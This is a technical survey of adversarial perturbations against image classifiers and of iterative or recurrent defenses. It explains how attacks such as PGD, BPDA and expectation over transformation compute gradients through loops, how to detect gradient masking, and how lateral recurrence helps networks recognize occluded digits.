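# Recurrent feedback and iterative inference as defenses against adversarial images

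## Adversarial perturbations and the case for repeated processing

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks that compute the label in one pass. Pixel values enter the first layer, each later layer transforms the previous layer's output, and the last layer produces a score for every label. A network that runs this fixed pass and optimizes nothing at test time is called a static model. Other classifiers reach a label through repeated updates, which is called iterative inference. They may send activity from later layers back to earlier ones, search a generative model for an image that matches the input, or adjust the input or their own parameters.

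Researchers have proposed many of these systems as defenses against adversarial perturbations, small changes to an image that an attacker chooses to make the classifier err. Such a defense can score well under attack for two reasons. The extra steps may push the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the label changes, farther from the image. Or they may leave the boundary where it was and only make the attacker's calculations harder. Distinguishing the two requires knowing what an attack computes and what its failure proves.

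### Perturbations and their bounds

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" and reported that a change too small to see could alter a network's prediction arbitrarily. The same altered images also misled networks that had different numbers of layers or were trained on different images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) noted that linear classifiers have the same weakness, so depth is not the cause.

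A classifier f assigns a score to each possible label for an image x, whose correct label is y. A perturbation δ succeeds if the highest score in f(x + δ) belongs to a label other than y and the size of δ is within a bound ε. Most papers use one of two measures of size. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

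The usual test-bed is CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value, or 3,072 values in all. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the classifier divides it by 255, so an L∞ bound of ε = 8/255 lets an attacker change each stored value by up to 8. For example, a pixel with red 120, green 64 and blue 200 can end up with red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 56 to 72, and blue from 192 to 208. The attacker can change all 1,024 pixels at once, each in a different direction.

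An L2 bound limits the combined size of the changes to an image. With ε = 0.5, the usual value for CIFAR-10, an attacker can change all 3,072 values by up to about 2.3 levels each, or a single value by up to 127.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the field's main leaderboard, that researchers choose these bounds so that the true label should stay the same within them. They also call resistance to such perturbations necessary but not sufficient for robustness, since many other changes to an image leave its content intact.

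### How an attacker searches

A white-box attacker knows the classifier completely. For iterative defenses, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) specify in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that the attacker knows the model optimizes at test time and has the parameters of the classifier and any auxiliary network, but cannot see the state of the random number generator. A black-box attacker knows less, and may either query the model and observe its outputs or build the perturbation on a separate network and hope that it transfers.

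The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs a loss L, a number that grows as the classifier's scores move away from the correct label, and it repeats one update:

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{proj}\Big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\,L(f(x+\delta^{(k)}),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

The search starts from a random point within the bound. At each step, the gradient ∇L gives the direction in which a small change to each of the 3,072 values raises the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same step α, for example 2/255. The projection then moves any value outside the allowed region back to its edge. Five steps of 2/255 in the same direction from the original value would change it by 10 levels, but the projection limits the change to 8.

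In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starts on five images from each of two datasets. The final losses lay close together, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack restricted to gradients would do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist. Their evidence comes from static networks, whose gradients are accurate and easy to compute. It does not cover defenses with obfuscated gradients, meaning gradients that are missing, noisy or vanishing.

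The same paper turned the attack into a method of training. Adversarial training looks for parameters θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_{\infty}\le\varepsilon} L(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is ordinary learning on the images that attack produces. The trainer runs about ten PGD steps on each batch of images, then adjusts θ so that the network classifies the perturbed images correctly. Each training iteration therefore takes nine times as much computation, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). All of this repetition happens before deployment, and the finished network is static.

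### Why measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the bound. Nobody can try every perturbation, and computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Evaluators instead run attacks and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. If an attack succeeds on 4,000 of 10,000 test images, the classifier is not robust on those 4,000, but the attack may have missed adversarial perturbations of the other 6,000. The true robust accuracy is therefore at most 60%, and a better attack could lower that bound.

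RobustBench's documentation includes a small demonstration on 50 images with one static model from 2019. The model classified 58% of the images correctly under a plain PGD attack and 54% under APGD, a variant of PGD with automatic step sizes. A second run with a different loss fooled the model on one of the 27 remaining images, lowering its accuracy to 52%. Measured accuracy also fell for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model. They reported 46% in 2017 against white-box attacks and over 64% against weaker black-box attacks, but by late 2020 the leaderboard on RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* listed their model at 44.04%.

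That lower number comes from AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Two are versions of APGD with different losses, one looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the last is a black-box search that uses no gradients. Certification methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving that, for some images, no allowed perturbation changes the label. This bound is often well below the true robust accuracy when the model was not trained for certification.

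### The static yardstick

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that an ordinary, undefended network labels 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and none under attack at ε = 8/255. Adversarial training has raised accuracy under attack considerably. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) reached 64.20% without outside data. The best entry in a 2025 copy of the RobustBench table, on Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* page, is a 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues, with 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68% on clean images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June 2026.

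Wu, Song and colleagues report a higher result in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (AAAI 2025): 74.97% for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. They ran AutoAttack themselves, and the 2025 table does not include their model. A defense that claims to gain from repeated inference therefore has to be compared with roughly 74 to 75%.

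Much of the recent progress came from synthetic training images and longer training. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 500 million samples, and the curves they fitted to many smaller runs level off near 90%. They estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading accelerator chips of the time. They conclude that scaling alone is impractical and call for better algorithms and architectures, which is a reason to consider classifiers that work differently.

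The RobustBench leaderboard does not rank most of those classifiers because it excludes models whose gradients are zero, models that randomize, and models with an optimization loop in the forward pass. Croce and colleagues explain that these features often make gradient attacks harder without making a model much more robust, and that no standard test measures such defenses reliably. The leaderboard still includes one network from 2021 with a neural ODE block, a layer whose output a numerical solver computes step by step. For most iterative defenses, though, the only figures come from attacks designed for the particular defense. An accuracy of 80% under a weak attack does not show more robustness than 73.71% under AutoAttack, because both figures are upper bounds on true robust accuracy and one may be much further above it than the other.

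### The argument from biological vision

The idea that loops should help has a source outside engineering. As an argument it runs:

1. Small perturbations that fool networks hardly ever fool people.
2. Human vision relies on feedback connections, which run from later stages of processing to earlier ones, and on lateral connections within a stage. Static networks compute in one direction only.
3. These connections let the brain check a first guess against the input and correct it, and this checking is a reason why people are hard to fool.
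4. An artificial network with similar loops will check its guesses to similar effect, even when the attacker knows about the loops.

If these premises hold, networks with feedback or lateral loops should resist adversarial perturbations better than static networks. All of the premises are empirical, and some are much better supported than others.

The claim that people are hard to fool is roughly right but needs qualifying. Salvatore and colleagues still wrote in 2026 that networks are nowhere near as robust as human vision. In a study by Bartoldson and colleagues, three team members classified the 2,629 test images that the team's best model got wrong, either before or after AutoAttack altered them. Assuming people would have labeled the other 7,371 correctly, average human accuracy is 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had erased the object or added a recognizable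 object of another class. Without those images, people score 96.46% and the network 79.49%. The gap is real but narrower than the benchmark suggests, and the human figures are based on labels from three people who knew the project.

The comparison is also difficult because nobody can compute a gradient through a human visual system. The perturbations in such studies are made on networks and transferred to people, so human robustness has been tested against nothing stronger than a black-box attack, and the measured figure is again an upper bound. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge this about their own numbers. They also cite mixed evidence for the loop hypothesis. Perturbations made on ordinary networks fooled people only when the viewing time was short, as one would expect if checking takes time, but those made on adversarially trained networks fooled people at small L2 sizes, and more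 viewing time did not necessarily help.

The anatomy in the second premise is not in dispute, but the connections' role in recognition is less certain. Experiments in which primates and people view degraded images bear on this question. Even if feedback helps with recognizing blurred or partly hidden objects, it may not explain people's resistance to adversarial perturbations. People also learn from years of moving, binocular vision, which might explain their robustness.

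The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. A check works well against errors that arise independently of it, but a white-box attacker optimizes against the guess and the check together, looking for an image whose wrong label passes the check. Whether such an image exists within the perturbation bound depends on where the decision boundary of the complete system lies, and the presence of a feedback loop does not determine that.

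Salvatore and colleagues collected images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence and estimated the dimension of the region these images occupy. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the region filled about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while natural images of a class span only 10 to 20. A region that fills nearly all of the dimensions passes close to every image. In a simplified model with ellipsoids, the expected squared distance from a random point to the region drops from about 500 to about 50 as the region grows to full dimension. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy rose as the region's dimension fell. This last result is a correlation, but it helps explain what it would mean for a defense to move the boundary, for example by moving the "dog" region away from photographs of cats.

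### Where the repetition can act

Iterative defenses update quite different things. In their 2022 evaluation, Croce and colleagues divide them into purification, which alters the input before classification, and adaptation of the model. A finer division is useful here because activations and parameters behave differently, and searching through a generative model is a separate case. In the table, η is a step size.

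| What the steps update | Typical update | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The input x | x ← x − η∇E(x), where E is low for natural-looking images | A static classifier labels the altered image |
| The activations h | h ← g(h, x), for a set number of steps or until h stops changing | The last layers read the label from h |
| The parameters θ | θ ← θ − η∇A(θ, x), where A is a loss that needs no label | The adjusted network labels x |
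| The latent variables z of a generator G | z ← z − η∇‖G(z) − x‖² | A classifier labels G(z), or the system picks the class whose generator matches x best |

Latent variables are the short list of numbers from which a generative model produces an image. The search over z replaces the photograph with the closest image the generator can produce, in the hope that the generator cannot reproduce the perturbation. Feedback and lateral connections belong to the row for activations, the only row where the design resembles the biology in the argument above. The other three draw more on optimization than on the visual cortex, but all four rest on the idea that a system should check its answer against the evidence before finalizing it.

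The nine defenses in the 2022 evaluation took between one and 40 gradient steps, and classification could take hundreds of times as long as with the underlying static model. Attacks also require more computation, because each PGD step needs the gradient of the final label's loss with respect to the original pixels, and that gradient must pass back through every update the defense has made.

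## How an attacker computes gradients through repeated inference

Each PGD step uses a gradient, which software computes in one backward pass if the model is static. If the model contains a loop, the same software may return a gradient that is zero, noisy or in the wrong direction, and PGD then fails even if an adversarial perturbation exists.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defense's design can prevent an attacker from computing useful gradients.

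Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect because the defense contains an operation without a useful derivative or because its arithmetic is unstable. For example, thermometer encoding, a defense from 2018, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually doesn't change the row, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere.

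Defenses that randomize the input or the network produce stochastic gradients. A gradient computed for one random draw may be of little use against the next.

The usual problem with iterative inference is vanishing or exploding gradients, which arise when a defense evaluates a network repeatedly and feeds each output back in as the next input. A loop that also rounds its values or adds noise can have shattered or stochastic gradients as well.

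Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defenses from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 whose papers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within the original papers' bounds. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and the stronger, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, or about 8/255. In 2022, Croce and colleagues tested nine iterative defenses and measured lower accuracy for all of them than the original papers had reported.

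### The gradient of an unrolled loop

Suppose a purifier starts from the image, x₀ = x, and applies the update xₜ₊₁ = g(xₜ) T times before a classifier f labels the result. Unrolling treats this loop as a network with T layers. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_x L = J_0^{\top} J_1^{\top} \cdots J_{T-1}^{\top}\, \nabla_{x_T} L(f(x_T), y), \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial g}{\partial x}\Big|_{x_t}$$

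The Jacobian Jₜ is a matrix that records how each output of step t changes with each of its inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image, it has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns. Software starts with the gradient at the end of the loop and multiplies it by one transposed Jacobian at a time, without constructing the full matrices.

If every Jacobian scales every vector by at most a factor c < 1, the gradient shrinks at least as fast as cᵀ over T steps. If every step stretches the gradient by at least c > 1, it grows at least that fast. Even factors close to 1 can push the gradient outside the range of 32-bit arithmetic, the usual format for neural networks, which cannot represent positive numbers much below 10⁻⁴⁵ or above about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Over 1,000 steps, a factor of 0.9 gives about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁶, which rounds to zero, and a factor of 1.1 gives about 2.5 × 10⁴¹, which overflows.

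Gradients often vanish because the loop converges. A loop that brings neighboring starting points to the same end point shrinks the differences between them, and the Jacobians measure this shrinking. A tiny gradient may therefore be accurate near the image, but it gives no information about a boundary farther away, where the loop starts to converge to a different end point.

Many recurrent classifiers differ from purifiers in one important respect: they feed the image into every step, hₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ, x). If the initial state h₀ does not depend on x, the derivative of the final state is a sum,

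$$\frac{dh_T}{dx} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} J_{T-1} \cdots J_{t+1} B_t, \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial g}{\partial h}\Big|_{h_t,\,x}, \quad B_t = \frac{\partial g}{\partial x}\Big|_{h_t,\,x}$$

The term for the last step contains no product of J's, so the late steps still supply a gradient even if the contributions of the early steps vanish. A purifier that uses x only as its starting point has no such term.

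### A purifier for a single number

A one-dimensional example shows the difference between a gradient that is useless to an attacker and a real gain in robustness. The "image" is a number x, and at each step the purifier moves it halfway to the nearer of two prototypes, −1 and +1. Starting from 0.3, it moves to 0.65, then 0.825, approaching 1. After T steps, a positive x becomes 1 − (1 − x)/2ᵀ, so the derivative of the output with respect to x is 1/2ᵀ. A classifier then labels the input "positive" if the purified number exceeds a threshold.

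Suppose the threshold is 0 and the attacker starts at x = 0.3 with a bound of ε = 0.35. After 10 purification steps the derivative is 1/1024. PGD uses only the derivative's sign, which is still correct, so the attack proceeds as if the purifier were absent. With steps of 0.05, x falls to 0.25, then 0.20, and the label flips once x drops below 0. After 200 purification steps the derivative is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which underflows to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point.

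The purifier sends every positive number toward +1 and every negative number toward −1, so the label still changes at 0. A perturbation just over 0.3 flips the label with or without the purifier. An evaluator who trusted PGD would wrongly conclude that the longer loop had made the classifier robust.

With a threshold of 0.25 and no purifier, x = 0.3 is only 0.05 from the boundary. With the purifier, even x = 0.24 moves to 0.62 in one step and ends near 1, so the label stays "positive" until x falls below 0. This increases the margin from 0.05 to 0.3, and no attack can change the label with a smaller perturbation, however much computation it uses.

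The gain is real, but moving the boundary from 0.25 to 0 hurts other inputs. The point x = −0.05 is now 0.05 from the boundary instead of 0.30, and x = 0.1 has a new label. Overall accuracy improves only if the prototypes represent the true classes better than the old threshold did. PGD stalls at 200 steps under either threshold, so its failure doesn't show whether they do.

### Exact gradients with less memory

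Backpropagation also uses memory in proportion to the number of steps, T, because it normally stores the intermediate results of every step to compute the Jacobians. *DiffAttack* (2023) identified this as the main obstacle to attacking diffusion purifiers, which remove noise from an image over many steps. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that tracking five denoising steps took up to 25 GB for a 2 GB diffusion model and images of 256 × 256 pixels.

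Gradient checkpointing reduces the memory by computing some results twice. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost*, adapted it to deep networks from older work on automatic differentiation. For a loop of n steps it works as follows:

1. Divide the loop into k segments and run it forward, storing only the state at the start of each segment.
2. Run the last segment forward again from its stored state, this time keeping everything inside it.
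3. Backpropagate through that segment, discard its contents, and repeat with the segment before it.

The computer holds about k saved states at a time, plus the n/k states of one segment. The sum k + n/k is smallest when k = √n. A loop of 900 steps then stores about 60 states instead of 900, but needs one additional forward pass. Chen and colleagues reduced the memory for a 1,000-layer network from 48 GB to 7 GB in this way. Applying the same idea within each segment can reduce memory to the order of log n, but the forward computation then rises to the order of n log n.

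Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, place a checkpoint at every step. They store the images in the computer's main memory and recompute one step at a time on the graphics processor, which keeps its memory use constant but roughly doubles the running time. Ordinary backpropagation ran out of graphics memory after 150 steps of a purifier that takes 1,500. Checkpointing makes it possible to attack such a long purifier, but 100 steps of PGD can still take several days. It also does not prevent vanishing gradients, so the gradient through the 200-step number purifier would still be zero.

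The adjoint method saves memory by solving a second, larger equation for the gradient instead of storing states. The result is close to the true gradient only if the solver's numerical error is small. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) used this method on a purifier governed by a stochastic differential equation. According to *ADBM* (2024), later researchers found the resulting attack flawed, and a subsequent attack computed correct gradients with checkpointing but used too few PGD steps or random samples for an adequate evaluation.

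### Implicit differentiation at a fixed point

Some networks run until their state stops changing. A deep equilibrium model, for example, uses a numerical solver to find a state z\* that its single layer f maps to itself:

$$z^* = f(z^*, x)$$

An attacker can differentiate this equation directly and ignore the path that the solver took. Write J for ∂f/∂z and B for ∂f/∂x, both at z\*. Since z\* itself depends on x, differentiating both sides gives

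$$\frac{dz^*}{dx} = J\,\frac{dz^*}{dx} + B \quad\Longrightarrow\quad (I - J)\,\frac{dz^*}{dx} = B$$

If I − J has an inverse, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_x L = B^{\top}\,(I - J^{\top})^{-1}\,\nabla_{z^*} L$$

In practice, the attacker avoids inverting the matrix by using a second solver to find the vector u that satisfies u = Jᵀu + ∇L, where ∇L is the loss gradient at z\*, and then multiplies u by Bᵀ. For example, the scalar update z ← z/2 + x settles at z\* = 2x, whose derivative with respect to x is 2. With J = 1/2 and B = 1, the formula gives the same value, 1/(1 − 1/2) = 2.

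When the powers of J shrink to zero, (I − J)⁻¹ equals I + J + J² + …, the same sum that comes from unrolling the recurrent network for infinitely many steps. But if a purifier uses x only as its starting point, x does not appear in the update, so B is zero and the formula gives a zero gradient.

The derivation also assumes that the solver has reached a fixed point, and the implicit gradient can be wrong when it hasn't. In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, Yang, Pang and Liu (2023) adversarially trained an equilibrium model on CIFAR-10 with a solver that stopped after eight iterations, far from convergence. A 10-step PGD attack with the implicit gradient left accuracy at 79.97%, higher than the model's 78.24% on clean images. Increasing the attack to 1,000 steps left it at 80.10%, so more computation did not compensate for the wrong gradient. With gradients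 from unrolling, the 10-step attack reduced accuracy to 37.07%, and Square, the black-box attack in AutoAttack, reduced it to 5.95%.

### Replacing the backward pass

When the true gradient is missing or useless, an attacker can substitute another. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, runs the real defense forward but uses the derivative of a simpler function on the way back. If a purifier g returns something close to its input, the simplest substitute is the identity function, whose derivative is 1:

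$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)), y) \approx \nabla_z L(f(z), y)\Big|_{z = g(x)}$$

The attacker purifies the current image, computes the classifier's gradient at the purified version, and uses it to take a PGD step on the unpurified image. This works against the 200-step number purifier. The classifier's gradient near 1 points downward, the attacker applies that direction to 0.3, and x crosses 0 a few steps later. Each step is only approximately right, so BPDA often needs more iterations. The forward pass still has to run the actual purifier. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both the forward and backward passes, the attack became far weaker or failed.

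The substitute does not have to be the identity function. For thermometer encoding, the substitute was a ramp that rises gradually where the encoding jumps. An adversarially trained network with this encoding had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack. BPDA reduced that to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

The identity approximates a loop less accurately as the loop grows longer and moves the image farther, and Croce and colleagues warn that it can be weak against defenses with many iterations. In a large recent example from Du and colleagues, an energy-based purifier with 1,500 steps kept 49.8% accuracy against BPDA but 6.08% against an attack using the exact gradient. They had trained a version with smooth activation functions for this test, so the lower figure does not directly apply to the original network. In the number example, by contrast,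 the exact gradient stalls and BPDA succeeds, so an evaluator has to try both.

*Keep It Real* (2025) found that the most effective way to compute gradients differed among purifiers that compress and reconstruct an image. One purifier resisted attacks that used gradients computed through the defense, but its robustness collapsed under BPDA, which uses gradients from a substitute. Against another, the true gradients gave the strongest attack or close to it, except at ε = 16/255, where a substitute based on a U-Net, an image-to-image network, sometimes did better.

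Several variants use more information from inside the loop. Croce and colleagues computed the classifier's gradient at each intermediate image and averaged the results to push the whole path toward a wrong label. Under this attack, one purifier with a published accuracy of 51.02% had an accuracy of 3.7%. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) backpropagated through a surrogate process with fewer steps than the real one. *DiffAttack* added a loss on intermediate reconstructions so the gradient did not have to come entirely from the end of the loop. In Du and colleagues' comparison, however, full gradients with the ordinary classification loss made a stronger attack.

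An attacker needs to target intermediate states when a defense reads its answer from one of them. Yang and colleagues estimated gradients for these states in two ways. They either updated a gradient estimate alongside the forward solver, or unrolled a few more steps from the chosen state and backpropagated through them. On an equilibrium model that stopped its solver early, PGD reduced accuracy to 51.90% with an unrolled gradient from the final state and to 29.38% with one from an intermediate state. When the defense used the third state, the best gradient came from unrolling the first.

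Finally, the attacker can avoid the loop by changing variables. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and produces only images that the purifier leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker can then compute the gradient of f(h(z)) without differentiating through the purifier. This requires many such images close to the original, as there may be when a purifier projects onto the outputs of a generative model. In the number example, the purifier leaves only −1 and +1 unchanged, and neither is close enough to 0.3 for the attacker to use.

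### Averaging over randomness

If a defense makes random choices, a perturbation has to work for most of them. Expectation over transformation (EOT) optimizes the average. For a random transformation t, the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients, which the attacker estimates from k draws:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[L(f(t(x)), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(f(t_i(x)), y)$$

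At each PGD step, the attacker runs the defense k times on the same image, with fresh randomness each time, and averages the gradients before updating the image. One of the ICLR 2018 defenses randomly resized and padded its input. Its creators' strongest attack used a small fixed set of resizing patterns and reduced accuracy on ImageNet photographs to 32.8%. They called an attack over many more patterns computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used this averaging method, EOT, and reduced accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031.

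When a defense contains a loop, every attack step has to run that loop, which multiplies the computation. Du and colleagues' attack on the 1,500-step purifier uses 100 PGD steps with 20 draws each, or three million purification updates per image, and checkpointing computes each update twice. Athalye and colleagues argue that a model is no more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

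Randomness also complicates measuring accuracy. If an evaluator counts an image as broken as soon as one random draw gives the wrong label, an unlucky draw can break an image that the defense nearly always classifies correctly. Measured accuracy is then no longer a safe upper bound on the accuracy of the averaged prediction. Du and colleagues ran one attack three times on the same 60 images and measured accuracies of 48%, 57% and 58% with a single draw per image, and 55%, 57% and 58% with 50 draws. Athalye and colleagues had guarded against this problem by also applying a stricter criterion, under which an attack succeeded only if the defense erred in all ten draws.

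### Attacks that skip the loop's gradient

An attacker who wants to transfer perturbations to a defense would naturally make them on the static classifier inside it, whose gradients are easy to compute. These perturbations should still work if the loop has not moved the decision boundary.

AutoAttack is a poor source of images for this purpose. By default, it returns the clean image when the classifier already misclassifies it or when the attack finds no adversarial perturbation. Croce and colleagues found this problem in the evaluation of a defense with a neural ODE layer. Its underlying static classifier kept 53.9% accuracy on 1,000 images under AutoAttack, so at least 539 of the returned images were clean. The full defense scored 60.9% on the returned images, but this apparent gain of seven points came from testing on mostly clean images.

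AutoAttack also does not increase the model's confidence in a wrong answer once it has found one, so its successful perturbations may barely cross the static model's boundary, and a slight shift can undo them. Croce and colleagues instead ran APGD against several losses on every image. They also advise transferring high-loss perturbations that failed to fool the static model. Accuracy fell to 52.2%, slightly below the static classifier's accuracy.

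Score-based black-box attacks query the defense itself and use the numerical scores it returns. The Square attack tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss, while zero-order PGD estimates the gradient by comparing the loss at slightly different inputs. Doing this separately for each value of a CIFAR-10 image would take 6,144 queries per gradient, so attackers usually change groups of values together.

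These attacks can expose gradient masking even in networks whose gradients appear sound. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, placed a small denoising network in front of a frozen CIFAR-10 classifier and trained it for at most one epoch at a very low learning rate. The system was fully differentiable and had no loop. On 500 images, its accuracy was 88% under PGD, but 1% under Square and 0% under BPDA. When the defense picked one of three such systems at random for each query, accuracy rose to 74% under Square, which is a black-box attack, but only to 3% under BPDA.

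Scores can also mislead an attacker. After about 25 steps, the number purifier's output rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic for x = 0.3 and its neighbors, so small changes to x don't change the score. A decision-based attack avoids this problem by using only the final label. It tries x = −0.05, gets the other label, and narrows the interval between the two points until it finds the boundary at 0. Croce and colleagues used RayS, an attack of this type, on a defense that raises the classifier's confidence in the label it already ranks highest. The defense's published accuracy was 79.2%, but accuracy under RayS was 66.6% both with and without the defense.

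### Signs of masking

Gradient masking means that a model's gradients are useless to an attacker, whatever the cause. Comparing attack results often reveals it, because some attacks should never do worse than others.

| Observation | Why it suggests masking |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | The longer search has more chances to raise the loss, so it is probably stuck |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | The white-box attacker has all the same information and more |
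| An attack on part of the system beats an attack on the whole | Anyone who can attack the whole can also attack the part |
| Random sampling finds perturbations that PGD misses | A useful gradient should do better than chance |
| A much larger bound hardly lowers accuracy | Every perturbation within the smaller bound is also within the larger one |
| Accuracy stays above zero with an unlimited bound | The attacker could replace the image with one from another class |

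Most of these come from Athalye and colleagues. Black-box results exposed the problem with thermometer encoding. Perturbations transferred from another model left 67% accuracy, while the white-box attack, which should be stronger, left 80%. The number purifier fails the sampling test. With ε = 0.35, a random point within the bound lies between −0.05 and 0.65, so about one in 14 flips the label even though PGD finds no adversarial example.

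Static networks can show the same signs. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), an iterative attack with the common cross-entropy loss left one static network with 16% accuracy even at ε = 255/255, which permits any image. An evaluator who sees such a result should repair the attack, for instance by changing the loss, before drawing any conclusion about the model.

Researchers who propose defenses now often run these checks themselves. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) raised the number of attack iterations from 1 to 200 and separately increased ε. Accuracy fell in both tests, and Square, a black-box attack, was weaker than the white-box attacks, as expected when gradients are not masked. These results rule out the crudest forms of masking, but Boytsov and colleagues' randomized ensemble shows how a defense that masks gradients can still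 pass the black-box comparison if the black-box attack is weak.

*DRIFT* (2025) adds a more direct test. It measures the gradient's size and checks whether the slopes it predicts in ten random directions match the measured change in loss after a small step. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, the gradients neither vanished nor exploded, and the slopes matched closely. The 200-step number purifier would pass the slope comparison because its computed gradient and measured slope are both zero, so the gradient's size is needed to reveal the problem. Even a correct, nonzero gradient describes the loss only near one point, so PGD can follow it to a local peak and miss an adversarial perturbation elsewhere within the bound.

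## Lateral recurrence and the recognition of degraded images

The simplest way to make an image classifier recurrent is to connect a layer to itself. With these lateral connections, a unit's activity depends partly on its neighbors' activity one step earlier, whereas top-down connections carry activity back from a later layer. Some top-down connections learn to reconstruct the activity of the layer below, but many recurrent classifiers learn all their connection strengths from labels, without reconstructing anything.

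Researchers built networks with lateral recurrence to study how primates recognize objects that are partly hidden, noisy or low in contrast. Their results provide much of the evidence that recurrence makes vision robust, but most of the experiments did not include adversarial attacks.

### The update of a recurrent convolutional layer

In a convolutional layer, each unit computes a weighted sum over a small patch of the layer below, and all positions share the same weights, called a kernel. Spoerer, McClure and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*, added two more sums. With ∗ for convolution, the activity of layer m at step t is

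$$h_m^{(t)} = N\Big(\max\big(0,\; W_m^{B} * h_{m-1}^{(t)} + W_m^{L} * h_m^{(t-1)} + W_m^{T} * h_{m+1}^{(t-1)} + b_m\big)\Big)$$

The kernel W^B carries bottom-up input, W^L lateral input and W^T top-down input. The function N scales down a unit's response when other features at the same location are active. The image h₀ stays the same throughout. At the first step the lateral and top-down terms are zero, so the network computes what a static model would. It then runs three more steps and gives its answer at the last one.

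The kernels cover 3 × 3 positions, so a first-layer unit initially responds to a 3 × 3 patch of the image. Lateral input from its neighbors widens this patch to 5 × 5 at the second step and 9 × 9 by the fourth. A unit whose initial patch is covered can therefore receive information from the visible parts of the digit around it.

This loop does little to obscure gradients, because it has only four steps and the image enters at each one. An attacker could unroll it and use PGD as on a static model. Spoerer and colleagues measured errors on clean and damaged digits but ran no attack.

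### Digits under debris

The main task used computer-generated digits in a single font, placed at random in 32 × 32 pixel images. In the debris condition, the network had to identify one digit covered by 10, 30 or 50 fragments of other digits. In the clutter condition, it had to identify three, four or five overlapping digits. A separate test added Gaussian noise to handwritten digits.

Recurrent connections add parameters, and the extra parameters alone could improve accuracy. Spoerer and colleagues therefore trained two larger feedforward networks as controls, one with twice as many features per layer and one with 5 × 5 kernels.

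| Connections | Parameters | Error with 50 fragments | Error with five digits | Error under the strongest noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up only | 9,898 | 75.63% | 19.57% | 39.04% |
| Bottom-up, more features | 38,218 | 68.49% | 16.50% | 35.15% |
| Bottom-up, larger kernels | 26,794 | 29.58% | 13.97% | 17.44% |
| Bottom-up and top-down | 19,114 | 17.01% | 15.80% | 8.69% |
| Bottom-up and lateral | 28,330 | 11.13% | 12.31% | 11.51% |
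| All three | 37,546 | 9.32% | 11.50% | 8.85% |

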